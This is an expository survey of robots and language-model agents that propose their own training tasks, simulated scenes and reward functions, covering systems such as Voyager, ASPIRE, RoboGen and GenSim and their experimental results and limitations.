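# Robots that generate their own training tasks and simulated environments

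## What it means for a robot to set its own training tasks

Most robots that learn are trained on tasks chosen by a person. For example, an engineer decides that a robot arm should learn to open a microwave oven, sets up a microwave for practice and defines what counts as success. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models and related systems for parts of this work. These systems can describe a new task, lay out a simulated kitchen or write the code that computes the score the arm learns from. In some cases, the software that runs the robot, rather than a person, chooses which skill to practice next.

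### How an arm learns to open a microwave

In robotics, a policy is the learned function or program that turns what a robot senses into actions. For the arm in front of the microwave, the inputs are camera images and its current joint angles, and the outputs are target joint positions. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a two-armed robot that take in three images and 14 joint readings and output 30 target positions at a time, enough for one second of movement at 30 steps a second.

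One way to get such a policy is to copy a person. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a procedure in which someone steers the real arm through the job with hand controls (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the robot's state. A model then learns to predict, from each recorded moment, what the arm did next. This is imitation learning, and its simplest form is called behavior cloning.

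Reinforcement learning can do without the demonstrator. The arm tries movements, and a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step, scores them. In the standard formulation, which Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the policy should maximize the sum

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

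where $r_1$ is the reward for the next step, $r_2$ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The reward function, $R$ for short, computes each of them from the state before the step, the action and the state after it. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes rewards that come late count for less.

Writing $R$ is the hard part. A reward of one point for an open door and nothing otherwise is easy to program, but an arm that starts with random movements may never reach the handle, so it would have nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore "shape" the reward by giving a little for approaching the handle, more for gripping it, and still more for the first few degrees of swing. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 attempt to teach a simulated robot to hammer in a nail. Rewarding only success failed. Shaped rewards worked after 50 hours of training, though the robot's grip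 was awkward. Adding 25 human demonstrations cut the training time to about six hours.

Nearly all such trial and error happens in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and collide, because a virtual arm can fail millions of times without breaking anything. This works very well for walking. The humanoid maker Figure trained a virtual copy of its robot to walk, then ran the resulting policy on the real machine. Handling objects is harder. A real microwave has a latch that sticks and a handle that flexes, and the simulator gets both slightly wrong. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance on real robots the sim-to-real gap. They commonly address it with domain randomization, which means training across so many random variations of physics and appearance that the real world resembles one more variation. Understanding AI reports that a group at the Allen Institute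 for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot movement across 94,200 virtual environments. The resulting policy managed several jobs with rigid objects on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The group left cloth, rope and tight insertions as open problems.

Two further kinds of policy build on foundation models, large models that developers pretrain on broad data such as text and images. The first is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a foundation model trained further to output robot actions from images and an instruction. Allshire and colleagues made their VLA from Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, by attaching a small module that generates movements and training both on robot recordings. The second kind is code as policy. As *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines it, a language model receives a description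 of the surroundings, a set of ready-made functions and an instruction, then writes a program to carry out the instruction. For the microwave, the program might call one function to locate the handle, another to close the gripper on it and a third to pull along an arc. A person can read such a program and see which line failed, which isn't possible with a VLA's weights.

### Why researchers want generated tasks

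Language models were trained on text that already existed. Potter cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of usable text, and there is no comparable stock of robot recordings. The largest open collection of teleoperated robot demonstrations is ABC-130K, which Allshire and colleagues released in June 2026. It holds 3,553 hours of recordings, in 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks. One robot pair running day and night would produce that much in five months. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) drew a little over 11,000 hours from nine open datasets, including simulated recordings.

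Collections of human motion data are much larger than those recorded from robots. In November 2026, NVIDIA opened 100,000 hours of first-person human recordings with hand and head tracking. But as O'Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, video of human hands doesn't include joint torques or show what a particular gripper can do. Recording data from the robot itself requires paying for a robot and an operator by the hour. Xian, Gervet and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalist Robots*, give the example of RT-1, an early robot model for which researchers ran 13 robots for 17 months. The resulting policy could reliably do little more than pick things up and put them down.

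Simulation removes the operator, but somebody still has to find a digital microwave with a working hinge, place it sensibly, write and debug the reward, and then repeat the work for a dishwasher. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) had already objected in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that a robot that learns throughout its life would need thousands of hand-written reward functions. They added that engineers who build easier versions of a task often guess wrong, because what looks easy to a person can be harder for the robot's learning method. Xian and colleagues proposed using foundation models to produce the tasks, scenes and rewards instead, and named the approach generative simulation.

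Most of the experts whom Understanding AI interviewed in 2026 doubted that varied simulation alone would close the sim-to-real gap. Generating tasks adds variety, but it does not by itself fix a simulator that models friction badly.

### Five slots

Training a robot to open the microwave involves five jobs, and either a person or the system may do each one. The jobs are to state the task ("open the door"), supply the scene (a kitchen, the microwave, the arm's starting pose), provide the training signal (a reward function, or demonstrations to copy), run the practice (make the attempts and shut the door again in between), and judge whether the door ended up open.

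The division follows the formal one fairly closely. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of what to achieve and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress toward it. The description belongs in the task slot and the function in the training-signal slot. Judgment of success has its own slot because a shaped reward may give the robot credit for touching the door handle, while success should depend only on the state of the door.

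In the table, "person" covers a person who wrote a rule in advance as well as one who stands by and watches.

| Setup | Task | Scene | Training signal | Practice | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in simulation | person | person | person | system | person |
| Reordering a fixed list | person writes the list, system picks from it | person | person | system | person |
| Autonomous practice | person | person | either | system, including resets | either |
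| Random variation | person | person sets the ranges, system draws from them | person | system | person |
| Self-proposed tasks | system | either | either | system | either |

In the three middle rows, a person still chooses the tasks, though people readily mistake these cases for the last row. Suppose an engineer writes down 200 kitchen tasks and a program keeps choosing whichever one the arm currently manages about half the time. This can speed up training a good deal, but the engineer wrote every task. Zhang and colleagues observe that methods for ordering practice usually take a family of tasks, a way of representing goals or a reward function as given. An arm that spends the night opening and closing a real microwave in an empty laboratory is autonomous in the everyday sense, but a person chose that task. A simulator that changes the door's weight, color and friction a thousand times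 produces a thousand versions of the same task. The Allen Institute's 94,200 environments vary in this way. Programs generated the scenes, but researchers selected the kinds of manipulation because simulators handle them well.

Whether a robot sets its own training tasks is a matter of degree. If random placement puts a cup in front of the microwave, the arm must move the cup first, so the task has changed even though its wording has not. Conversely, if the proposer (the component that decides which task the robot practices next) can only combine five verbs with ten objects, it is in effect choosing from a fixed list of fifty tasks. A fair measure is how much of what the robot practiced people could have written down before training began.

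### From curiosity to language models

The idea of a machine that picks its own practice is much older than language models. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, started from a controller with a world model, a module that learns to predict what the surroundings will do next. An earlier version of the scheme rewarded the controller whenever a prediction failed. The flaw is that pure noise never becomes predictable, so the controller keeps going back to it and learns nothing. The 1991 design rewards improvement instead. The controller's "curiosity goal" is to maximize

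$$E\left[\sum_{t \ge t_0} \gamma^{\,t-t_0}\, \Delta o_C(t+1)\right]$$

where $\Delta o_C$ is the change in the estimated reliability of the predictions that the latest observation brings about. In an artificial world of 100 states, partly random and partly lawful, the error on the lawful part fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

Oudeyer and colleagues tested the principle on a physical robot. They point out that a robot that simply seeks out high prediction error might keep running into a wall, since it cannot predict the bounce. Their method divides the robot's experience into regions, tracks how fast prediction error is falling in each, and favors actions where the error is expected to fall fastest. They placed a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch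 and bite. It first acted at random, then spent a while looking around, then bit and bashed at the air, and only later directed each action at the toy that responded to it.

To check whether this was an accident, the researchers built a simulated copy of the setup from recorded data and ran it 200 times. In every run the robot reached a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and in 78% it did the same with bashing. The full sequence of stages appeared in 34%. Nobody had programmed either skill as a target, but people had supplied the movements, sensors and toys, and had arranged the mat so that everything came to rest before the next action.

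The AIBO chose actions that it expected to improve its predictions, and it had no stated goal that it could fail to reach. Colas and colleagues distinguish such prediction-based motives from systems that set their own goals and learn to achieve them, which they call autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) took a step toward such systems in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained one network to recognize goals of suitable difficulty for the current policy and a second to generate more like them, so that the goals got harder as the policy improved. The order and timing of the goals could surprise the researchers, but the generator was limited to a space of goals they had defined, and training was complete once the policy could reach every feasible goal in that space.

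Describing goals in language loosened this limit. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) described an agent's situation in words to a language model and asked it what the agent should do next. The agent then earned a reward whenever a caption of what it had just done was close enough in meaning to one of the suggestions. They tried this in Housekeep, a simulated household in which a robot tidies objects, and in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. In Crafter, 64.9% of the suggested goals were sensible, suited to the moment and achievable. Most of the rest either didn't fit the situation or defied common sense, and about 5% were impossible in the game, such as building a house. Agents trained this way usually matched or beat the alternatives on later tasks. The goals could in principle be any sentence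 in English, but a goal could earn a reward only if some caption could match it, so the people who wrote the captioning rules still limited the range of useful goals, though it was much wider than before.

Voyager, a Minecraft agent that proposes its own tasks and stores what it learns as code, appeared the same spring, as did the position paper by Xian and colleagues. The system RoboGen put that paper's plan into practice later that year. The position paper contains no experiments, but it shows GPT-4 generating several parts of a training task in sequence. Asked how it would clean a kitchen, the model listed chores. For sweeping, it broke the work into steps, named the objects the room should contain, gave them coordinates and turned the coordinates into simulator code. It also wrote a reward function for grasping the broom, which gives the full reward once the gripper is close to the broom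 and the broom lies between the fingers, without checking that the fingers have closed.

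## Skill libraries written as code, from Voyager to robots

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to the game Minecraft and ran a cycle much like the one Xian and colleagues had proposed. Minecraft sets no final goal. Players gather materials from a world of blocks and craft them into tools, and each tool gives access to the next material, from wood to stone, iron and diamond.

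### How Voyager acquires a skill

Before each task, Voyager gives GPT-4 a text description of the bot's situation (inventory, nearby blocks, landscape, health, position) and lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. It instructs GPT-4 to "discover as many diverse things as possible" without choosing anything too hard yet. GPT-4 must answer with a short phrase in a set form, such as "Smelt 5 raw iron". Voyager rules out building, placing, planting and trading tasks because it can't see the screen to confirm the results.

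GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its prompt lists ready-made functions, such as `mineBlock` and `smeltItem`, and up to five stored programs that look relevant. The game runs the new program and reports missing materials, for example that a stick needs two more planks. The code interpreter reports errors, as when GPT-4's code called for an acacia axe, which Minecraft doesn't have. A separately prompted GPT-4 serves as the verifier. It judges from the bot's state whether the task succeeded, for example by counting the iron ingots in the inventory after a smelting task. If the task failed, the verifier also gives advice. GPT-4 uses all this feedback to revise the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager records the task as failed and moves on.

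Once the verifier accepts the result, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, describes the program in at most six sentences. An embedding model converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. Voyager stores the program under that vector. For a later task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. Voyager embeds the suggestion along with the latest game feedback and retrieves the five programs whose vectors are closest to the resulting one.

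Wang and colleagues print a smelting program that checks the inventory for a furnace, calls `craftFurnace` if there is none, places the furnace on a free neighboring block and smelts five pieces of raw iron with coal. `craftFurnace` must be an earlier skill, since it is neither a ready-made function nor defined in this program. A later program for an iron pickaxe could call the smelting program in the same way, which is how short programs combine into long behaviors.

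### What the Minecraft experiments found

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general methods for turning a language model into an agent, after adapting them to the game. ReAct alternates reasoning with action, Reflexion adds written reflection on failures, and AutoGPT splits a goal into subgoals. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other methods, and travelled 2.3 times as far. The table gives the number of rounds each method needed to make its first tool of each material, averaged over three runs.

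| Method | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

The library made little difference to the early tools, but it helped later, when the version without it stopped finding new things. The researchers also put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and set it four tasks it hadn't practiced: making a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and collecting a bucket of lava. With its library, Voyager completed each task in all three attempts, in 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed once at the pickaxe. AutoGPT completed none of the four tasks on its own. With Voyager's library, it completed three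 of them at least once, so the stored programs were of some use to an agent that hadn't written them.

The researchers then removed or replaced one part of Voyager at a time. Replacing the automatic curriculum with a random one caused the largest loss, cutting the number of items found by 93%. The random version drew its next target from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, many of which require tools the bot would not yet have had. Much of the loss therefore came from attempting tasks in an unworkable order, and GPT-4 already knew a lot about the right order from text about Minecraft. A hand-written list of ten steps toward a diamond also did worse than the automatic curriculum, though the score measured the variety of items found, which put a list leading to one item at a disadvantage.

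Removing self-verification cut the number of items Voyager found by 73%. In that variant, every task got four rounds of programming even if the first had worked, so 160 rounds covered at most 40 tasks. Some of the loss therefore came from rounds spent on tasks that had already succeeded, and the experiment doesn't show how much came from moving on after a failure. Withholding the game's messages or the code's error messages also lowered the count, but by less. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5, and a newer version of GPT-4 performed about the same as the original.

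Voyager does not handle physical objects. One call to `mineBlock` finds a block, walks the bot to it, digs it out and picks it up. The programs work with exact names and coordinates, so they don't have to deal with objects that slip, jam or drop out of sight, and a bot that dies comes back nearby with its inventory intact. GPT-4's weights never change. Voyager stores what it learns in its programs and task lists, and Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, count reusable skills as part of the learner, the part of a system that carries task ability. Even in Minecraft, GPT-4 proposed crafting a copper sword, which the game lacks, and the verifier sometimes failed to accept spider string as evidence that the bot had killed a spider.

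### Diagnosing failures on a robot

Robot versions soon followed, including one that Tziafas and Kasaei published in 2024. It stores a second program with each skill to test whether the skill succeeded. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the system adds a skill to its library only if that test passes on the simulator's state. It also turns recurring code into new shared functions.

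Such a test can show that a can is still on the table, but not whether the robot misjudged the can's position from its camera images, its fingers slipped or its planner found no path. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a project of NVIDIA and four universities, concentrates on this problem. Its coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and repairs programs in a loop, gets a record of every call to a perception, planning or movement function. The record contains the inputs, the outputs, any error and the camera frames from just before and after the call.

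In one simulated household, the robot had to fetch a radio from a table. It found the radio but repeatedly failed to drive up to it. The record showed that the vision call had worked but the navigation calls kept returning planning errors. The agent traced these errors to target positions within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside a buffer that the planner keeps clear to avoid collisions. It rewrote the program to try approaching from other directions, and the robot picked up the radio.

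Afterward, ASPIRE stored a piece of advice rather than a radio-fetching program. The advice was that when planning errors recur close to an obstacle, the robot should sample other approach directions before looking and grasping again. Each entry describes the symptom, the conditions for use and the repair, sometimes with a sketch of code. Later agents read it and write their own programs. A coordinating agent admits an entry only if a fresh agent, using the proposed advice, reproduces the success on the original task. If an agent keeps patching a strategy that doesn't work, ASPIRE can switch to evolutionary search, in which the agent writes and runs several different programs, then uses the best three and their remaining failures to write the next batch.

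People supply ASPIRE's tasks as a fixed list. The coordinator picks the next one, perhaps to fill a gap in the library or to try out a recent discovery. Lu and colleagues' system therefore changes only the order of its tasks, although they call the loop open-ended. Voyager does not work from a fixed list.

### What ASPIRE's library adds

The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 as the coding agent. LIBERO-Pro is a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which objects are moved or instructions are changed, so a memorized movement fails. Robosuite tests one- and two-armed manipulation, and BEHAVIOR-1K tests household tasks. The comparison systems were CaP-Agent0, an earlier coding agent, and π0.5, a vision-language-action model.

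| Test | ASPIRE | CaP-Agent0 | π0.5 | Program by a human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro, 60 short tasks | 72% | 18% | 13% | – |
| Robosuite, 7 tasks | 81% | 68% | – | – |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, soda can | 88% | 72% | – | 72% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, radio | 88% | 56% | – | 36% |

For each short task, ASPIRE practiced on 15 layouts and then ran one finished program on 50 others. CaP-Agent0 wrote a new program for each layout and could retry during the test. Comparing a system that had practiced the task with one that had not is a fair way to measure the value of practice, but it shows little about the library. The paper's breakdown by component doesn't isolate the library either. Adding trace-guided repair and stored skills together raised success on the short tasks from 14% to 62%, and adding evolutionary search raised it to 72%.

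A better test of the library used LIBERO-Pro's long tasks, which the agent had not practiced. It wrote one program per task and could not debug it. The agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with an empty library, 13.7% with skills from 25 shorter tasks, 21.5% with skills from 50, and 30.5% with skills from 90. CaP-Agent0 succeeded 3.8% of the time.

In another experiment, with the stronger Claude Opus 5, the researchers used the completed library to rerun five tasks on which the agent had done poorly. Success rates on two drawer tasks rose from 0% to 52% and 72%, while a task that required putting a mug in a microwave stayed at 0%. The reruns also gave the agent more time to debug, so the gains can't be attributed to the library alone.

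Stronger models may need the library less. On ten tasks with moved objects and no evolutionary search, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.6% starting from an empty library and 97% with skills carried over from other tasks. The newer Opus 5.5 scored 99.2% and 97%. These were separate runs, but they showed no visible benefit from the library for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also found solutions that weaker models missed. When a shelf was too low for a hand holding an upright book, it knocked the book flat and pushed it under, succeeding 68% of the time, compared with 0% for Opus 4.6. With evolutionary search, Opus 5.5 reached 99% across all 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks.

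The researchers gave skills from a simulated single arm to an agent programming a real two-armed robot with different control functions. The agent still had to write and debug its own programs. It placed a bowl on a plate in 20 out of 20 trials with or without the stored skill, but the skill cut the model's token use from 8.7 to 5.1 million. For lifting a soda can, the skill raised success from 13 to 19 out of 20 and cut tokens from 62 to 6.6 million. On the drawer task, success rose from 0 to 11 out of 20. People had picked the matching skill for each task, so the test does not show whether the agent would have found it.

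The same robot model later solved a Rubik's Cube with GPT-6 Astra as the agent, which kept written notes on how to hold the cube and turn one layer. The first attempt ended unsolved after 51 minutes, and the next two succeeded in 39 and 77 minutes. Time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes in the first attempt to 3 in the last. That drop somewhat overstates the learning, because the time spent inspecting the cube was averaged over 25 turns in the last attempt and only three in the first. A person gave the initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between attempts.

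### Hidden conditions in a stored skill

A program that worked once may depend on unstated conditions. Voyager's smelting skill checks for a furnace but not for coal or raw iron, although GPT-4 was instructed to include such checks. Another printed skill, for making planks, has a bug. It searches the inventory for a log and fetches one if there is none, but then uses the old, empty search result and requests a plank with no name from the game. A bot that already carries a log will pass the verifier every time and never reach the faulty lines.

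Robot libraries use several methods intended to expose such conditions. ASPIRE's entries include guidance on when to apply them. Zhang and colleagues' play system gives its task proposer each skill's success record and a reliability grade. *ReSkill* (2026) tests programs repeatedly, stage by stage, then freezes them so that they don't change during use.

A frozen skill can still fail if its surroundings change. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied how software agents' skills stop working without warning when an outside service or code package changes. Their method extracts each skill's assumptions and checks them against current conditions. It caught 76% of known breakages and raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. A moved camera or worn gripper could invalidate a robot skill in the same way, but ASPIRE checks each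 entry only when admitting it to the library.

### When more skills make things worse

A stored skill is useful only if the agent finds it. In 309 trials, Voyager's search ranked the right program first 80.2% of the time and among the top five 96.5% of the time. Larger collections are harder to search. In a test by Li (2026), summarized in *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a model chose the right skill about 96–98% of the time from 16 to 32 options, 78% from 128 and 64% from 256. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the drop in performance came when the number of available skills rose from one to ten, usually because the model called no skill at all, and a further increase to 30 changed little.

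Better search can postpone the problem. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) compared methods on SkillsBench, a set of computer tasks. Similarity search roughly like Voyager's scored 19.3, below the 25.0 the model scored without any search. A method that also follows dependencies between skills scored 31.0 and kept an advantage in libraries of up to 2,000 skills.

Near-duplicates also clutter a skill library. Voyager's published skills include smelting five raw iron and catching five fish, with the number fixed in the code, so a request for three may produce another entry. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that some models filled their libraries with overlapping skills this way. It also found that one incorrect skill could mislead a model on a series of later tasks, and that improvement was associated more with repairing skills than with having many.

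In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues use the title phrase for what happens when skills pile up and nobody removes those with poor results: search gets worse, irrelevant skills enter the prompt and performance stalls. They cite SkillsBench results in which human-curated skills added 16.2 percentage points and skills written by language models added nothing. *SoK* (2026) puts the average effect of self-written skills on the same benchmark at −1.3 points, and contrasts this with Voyager, which could test each program by running it in the game. Pruning can help. In a spreadsheet experiment in *Selm* (2026), accuracy stayed at 17.5% when the library grew from five skills to ten, then rose to 30% in the next round, when the system added two more and marked down four.

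However, a large skill library isn't necessarily harmful. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found almost no difference between giving agents only the skills for the current task and giving them every skill accumulated so far. Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents that work on computers.

In ASPIRE's test on long robot tasks, the average success rate rose as the library grew, but some tasks got worse. Under changed instructions, success at turning on a stove and placing a pot on it fell from 68% with skills from 50 tasks to 26% with skills from 90. Putting mugs on two plates fell from 28% to 8% and then to 0% as the library grew from 25 source tasks to 90. Lu and colleagues suspect stale or misleading entries. Chance could also explain the drops, since each figure depends on a single program. In three separate practice runs that all began with empty libraries, the same drawer task scored 0%,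 100% and 0%. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing several programs per task at each library size.

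## Generating tasks, scenes and training signals in simulation

Voyager practices in an existing computer game, and ASPIRE's agent debugs its programs in simulated rooms that people built. In generative simulation, software also builds the environment. Xian and colleagues, who proposed the approach, wanted foundation models to generate only the task, the scene and the reward function, and to leave the movements to reinforcement learning or a similar method. Foundation models learn from text and pictures, which contain a lot of information about which objects stand in a kitchen and what people do with them, but almost none about contact forces or joint torques. Xian and colleagues expected the generated scenes to resemble real rooms more than random arrangements do, since random placement can leave a water bottle hanging in mid-air.

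### From a microwave to a trained arm

*RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) turned the proposal into a working system. One example task is heating soup in a microwave. The cycle begins with a robot, here a single arm, and an object that RoboGen draws at random from a list of household items. If the object is a microwave, the prompt to GPT-4 gives its category, its moving parts and the joints that connect them, here one hinge for the door and another for the timer knob. The prompt also includes a finished example about an oven and rules out some kinds of task, such as cleaning the object or taking it apart.

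GPT-4 generates several tasks. In one, the arm puts a bowl of soup in the microwave, closes the door and sets the timer. GPT-4 also lists the other object this task needs, the bowl of soup, and the joints the arm will have to move. For walking robots and soft materials such as dough, RoboGen gives GPT-4 a few example tasks to start from instead of an object.

RoboGen then builds the scene. The microwave comes from a collection of 3D models with working joints, but RoboGen still has to find a model of the bowl. GPT-4 also suggests other objects that could plausibly be nearby, which makes the scene more like a real room. For each object, RoboGen searches Objaverse, a library of more than 800,000 3D models, and takes the ten whose labels are closest in meaning to the object's description. Many labels are unreliable, so a vision-language model captions a picture of each candidate, and GPT-4 decides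 from the caption whether the object suits the task.

GPT-4 then supplies sizes, joint angles and positions for the objects. Library models often have unrealistic sizes, so the new sizes must be realistic and make the task possible. For example, a drawer must be bigger than the book that goes into it. The joint angles set the starting state, so that a door the robot has to open starts closed. Positions also depend on the task. If the robot has to take a knife off a chopping board, the knife must start on the board. If two objects overlap, RoboGen pushes them apart.

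GPT-4 also breaks the task into shorter steps and picks a method for each. Motion planning computes a collision-free path, which suits reaching for the bowl. Reinforcement learning suits steps with continuous contact, such as turning a knob, and for these GPT-4 writes a reward function that uses positions and joint angles from the simulator. Trajectory optimization is used for dough and other soft materials. It repeatedly adjusts a complete sequence of movements, using the simulator's equations to calculate which changes would bring the dough closer to its target shape. For a task almost identical to the soup example, GPT-4 produced seven steps, four for motion planning and three for reinforcement learning.

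RoboGen works through the steps in order, running the learning method eight times on each and starting the next step from the end state that earned the most reward. A step that needs reinforcement learning usually takes two to three hours, and an average task takes four to five hours on eight processor threads.

Manipulation is easier for the simulated arm than for a real one. It holds things with a suction cup instead of fingers, which avoids much of the difficulty of grasping objects of different sizes. Its learned policies get the state of each object directly from the simulator instead of from camera images. RoboGen also trains each step separately, so it produces a collection of individual solutions rather than a single policy that can do many things. Its designers see these solutions as demonstrations that others could use to train a more general robot.

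### How often RoboGen succeeds

The researchers compared 106 tasks generated by RoboGen with several hand-written sets. They used self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the task descriptions share, so a lower score means more variety. RoboGen's descriptions scored 0.284, making them about as varied as those in the hand-written sets BEHAVIOR-100 (0.299) and RLBench (0.317). Pictures of RoboGen's scenes differed more from one another than pictures from the other sets. Neither measure shows whether the robot has to move differently from one task to the next, and the full list of generated tasks has three entries for opening the lid of a trash can and the same lamp task twice.

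Manual inspection of 155 tasks generated by RoboGen found 13 with a faulty scene and six with a faulty training signal, none of which the system had caught. In one task, the arm had to load paper into a printer whose tray couldn't move. In another, the reward function for folding a chair rewarded the arm for unfolding it.

Wang, Xian and colleagues then ran the learning stage several times on each of 69 tasks and had a person judge videos of the results. On average, 77.4% of the runs succeeded. This figure covers only tasks whose training signals were already correct, so it overstates how often the whole cycle works. Results also varied widely between tasks. The arm learned to open a drawer in three-quarters of the runs but a microwave door in only a quarter, and in one test it never learned to open a dispenser's lid. It succeeded in every run at opening a window halfway, but that task is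 also listed among the 19 faulty ones. The window was already open at the start, so the arm got credit without doing anything unless the researchers repaired the scene first.

A legged robot also got a perfect score on a task that required it to jump higher than five meters, far beyond what real walking robots can do. All of RoboGen's results come from simulation, and the researchers describe the sim-to-real gap as a basic limit of the approach.

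The choice of learning method made a large difference. When the researchers allowed only reinforcement learning on 12 tasks with jointed objects, learning failed completely on most of them. This is likely because the arm had to find the handle by chance, whereas motion planning takes the gripper straight to it.

What the robot has learned does not affect what it practices next, although Wang, Xian and colleagues call the cycle self-guided. The prompt for a new task contains only an object or some example tasks, whereas Voyager's includes information about earlier successes and failures. An arm that has just failed to open the microwave may therefore be given the soup task next.

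### Writing tasks as programs

Gen2Sim, by Katara and colleagues, appeared at about the same time as RoboGen. It also used a language model to write tabletop tasks and reward functions, for both solid and jointed objects. According to Wang, Xian and colleagues, RoboGen adds scene generation and the automatic choice among learning methods.

In *GenSim*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) instead wanted to generate many tasks and train one policy on all of them, hoping that it would also manage tasks it had never practiced. The tasks take place on a simulated tabletop, where an arm with a suction gripper moves blocks, bowls, rope and similar objects. Each task consists of an instruction in English and a program that places the objects and specifies where the arm should pick up each one and where it should put it down. The same program can therefore also produce demonstrations for the policy to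 copy.

In GenSim's exploratory mode, the prompt gives GPT-4 a list of the available objects, some good tasks, the names of all the tasks so far, and a few bad proposals with the reasons they are bad. GPT-4 then describes a new task, chooses existing programs to use as examples, and writes the code. In the goal-directed mode, a person names a target task, and GPT-4 either programs it directly or proposes simpler tasks that should help a policy learn it.

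If the new program runs and completes its own demonstration, GPT-4 judges three times whether the task is different enough from the existing ones and whether the code does what the description says. GenSim adds the task to its library only if the three judgments agree. One proposed task was to move colored pieces from one set of holes to another in a given color order. In one judgment, GPT-4 rejected it as too similar to an existing task, and in another, it noted that the code ignored the order. Starting from ten human-written tasks, GenSim generated 120.

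Each task that enters the library can therefore shape later proposals, unlike in RoboGen. But GPT-4's input still includes only the tasks, not how well the policy performs them. New proposals also tend to resemble tasks already in the library. Color-matching tasks became common while tasks with rope stayed rare, and GPT-4 sometimes gave one task, such as putting colored blocks into colored bowls, several names.

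Wang, Ling and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and the open model Code Llama on roughly 100 of GPT-4's programs from the library, so that each would write a program from little more than a task's name. Both got better at this, though GPT-4 stayed ahead on ten tasks that weren't in the training data. Without fine-tuning, Code Llama repeated the example in its prompt or gave random answers. The result shows that a cheaper model can pick up some of a stronger model's skill at writing tasks. It doesn't show that a proposer can improve by learning from its own tasks, which the researchers left for later work.

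GenSim's tasks all consist of picking things up and putting them down. In *GenSim2*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) moved on to laptops, safes, drawers and boxes with lids, for which a start and an end position are not enough. They gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, a picture of the scene and a set of marked points on the object. The model writes rules for how the gripper should line up with these points, and an optimizer computes a gripper position that satisfies them. The model then adds the movements before and after contact. Because the rules refer to points on the object rather than fixed coordinates, one solution can work for many different laptops.

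GenSim2 generated 100 tasks, half of them with several steps, such as opening a box, putting a ball inside and closing it. To build a long task, it prompts GPT-4 either to invent the whole task and then split it up, or to combine short tasks from the library. The table shows how many of the generated tasks each method solved.

| Method | One-step tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGen | 58% | 43% |
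| GenSim2, inventing the whole task with GPT-4 | – | 54% |
| GenSim2, inventing the whole task with OpenAI o1 | – | 60% |
| GenSim2, combining tasks from the library | 78% | 68% |

The 78% figure is for GenSim2's one-step tasks in general, which don't need combining. Hua and colleagues attribute their lead over RoboGen to the planner, since RoboGen depends on a generated reward function and reinforcement learning, either of which can fail. Combining tasks from the library worked best because each part already had a solution, and most of the remaining failures came where one part had to follow another.

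The newest system of this kind, *AnyTask* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers more tasks but gives the language model less freedom. A person supplies a family of tasks, such as pick-and-place, and a description of the robot and its workspace. The language model then chooses objects from a database and writes a specific task, such as pushing a pear diagonally until it lies between a ball and a fork. For each task, it writes five functions, which set up the scene, check for success, describe the state, compute a reward and perform the task. It writes the success check first and uses it as a guide for the other four, so that all five describe the same task.

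In a test with 20 tasks, 84% of the programs written by o3-mini ran without errors. The share rose to 96% when the researchers added advice about common mistakes to the prompt. AnyTask's task descriptions had a self-BLEU score of 0.352, compared with 0.494 for RoboGen. RoboGen's own paper reports 0.284 for RoboGen, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

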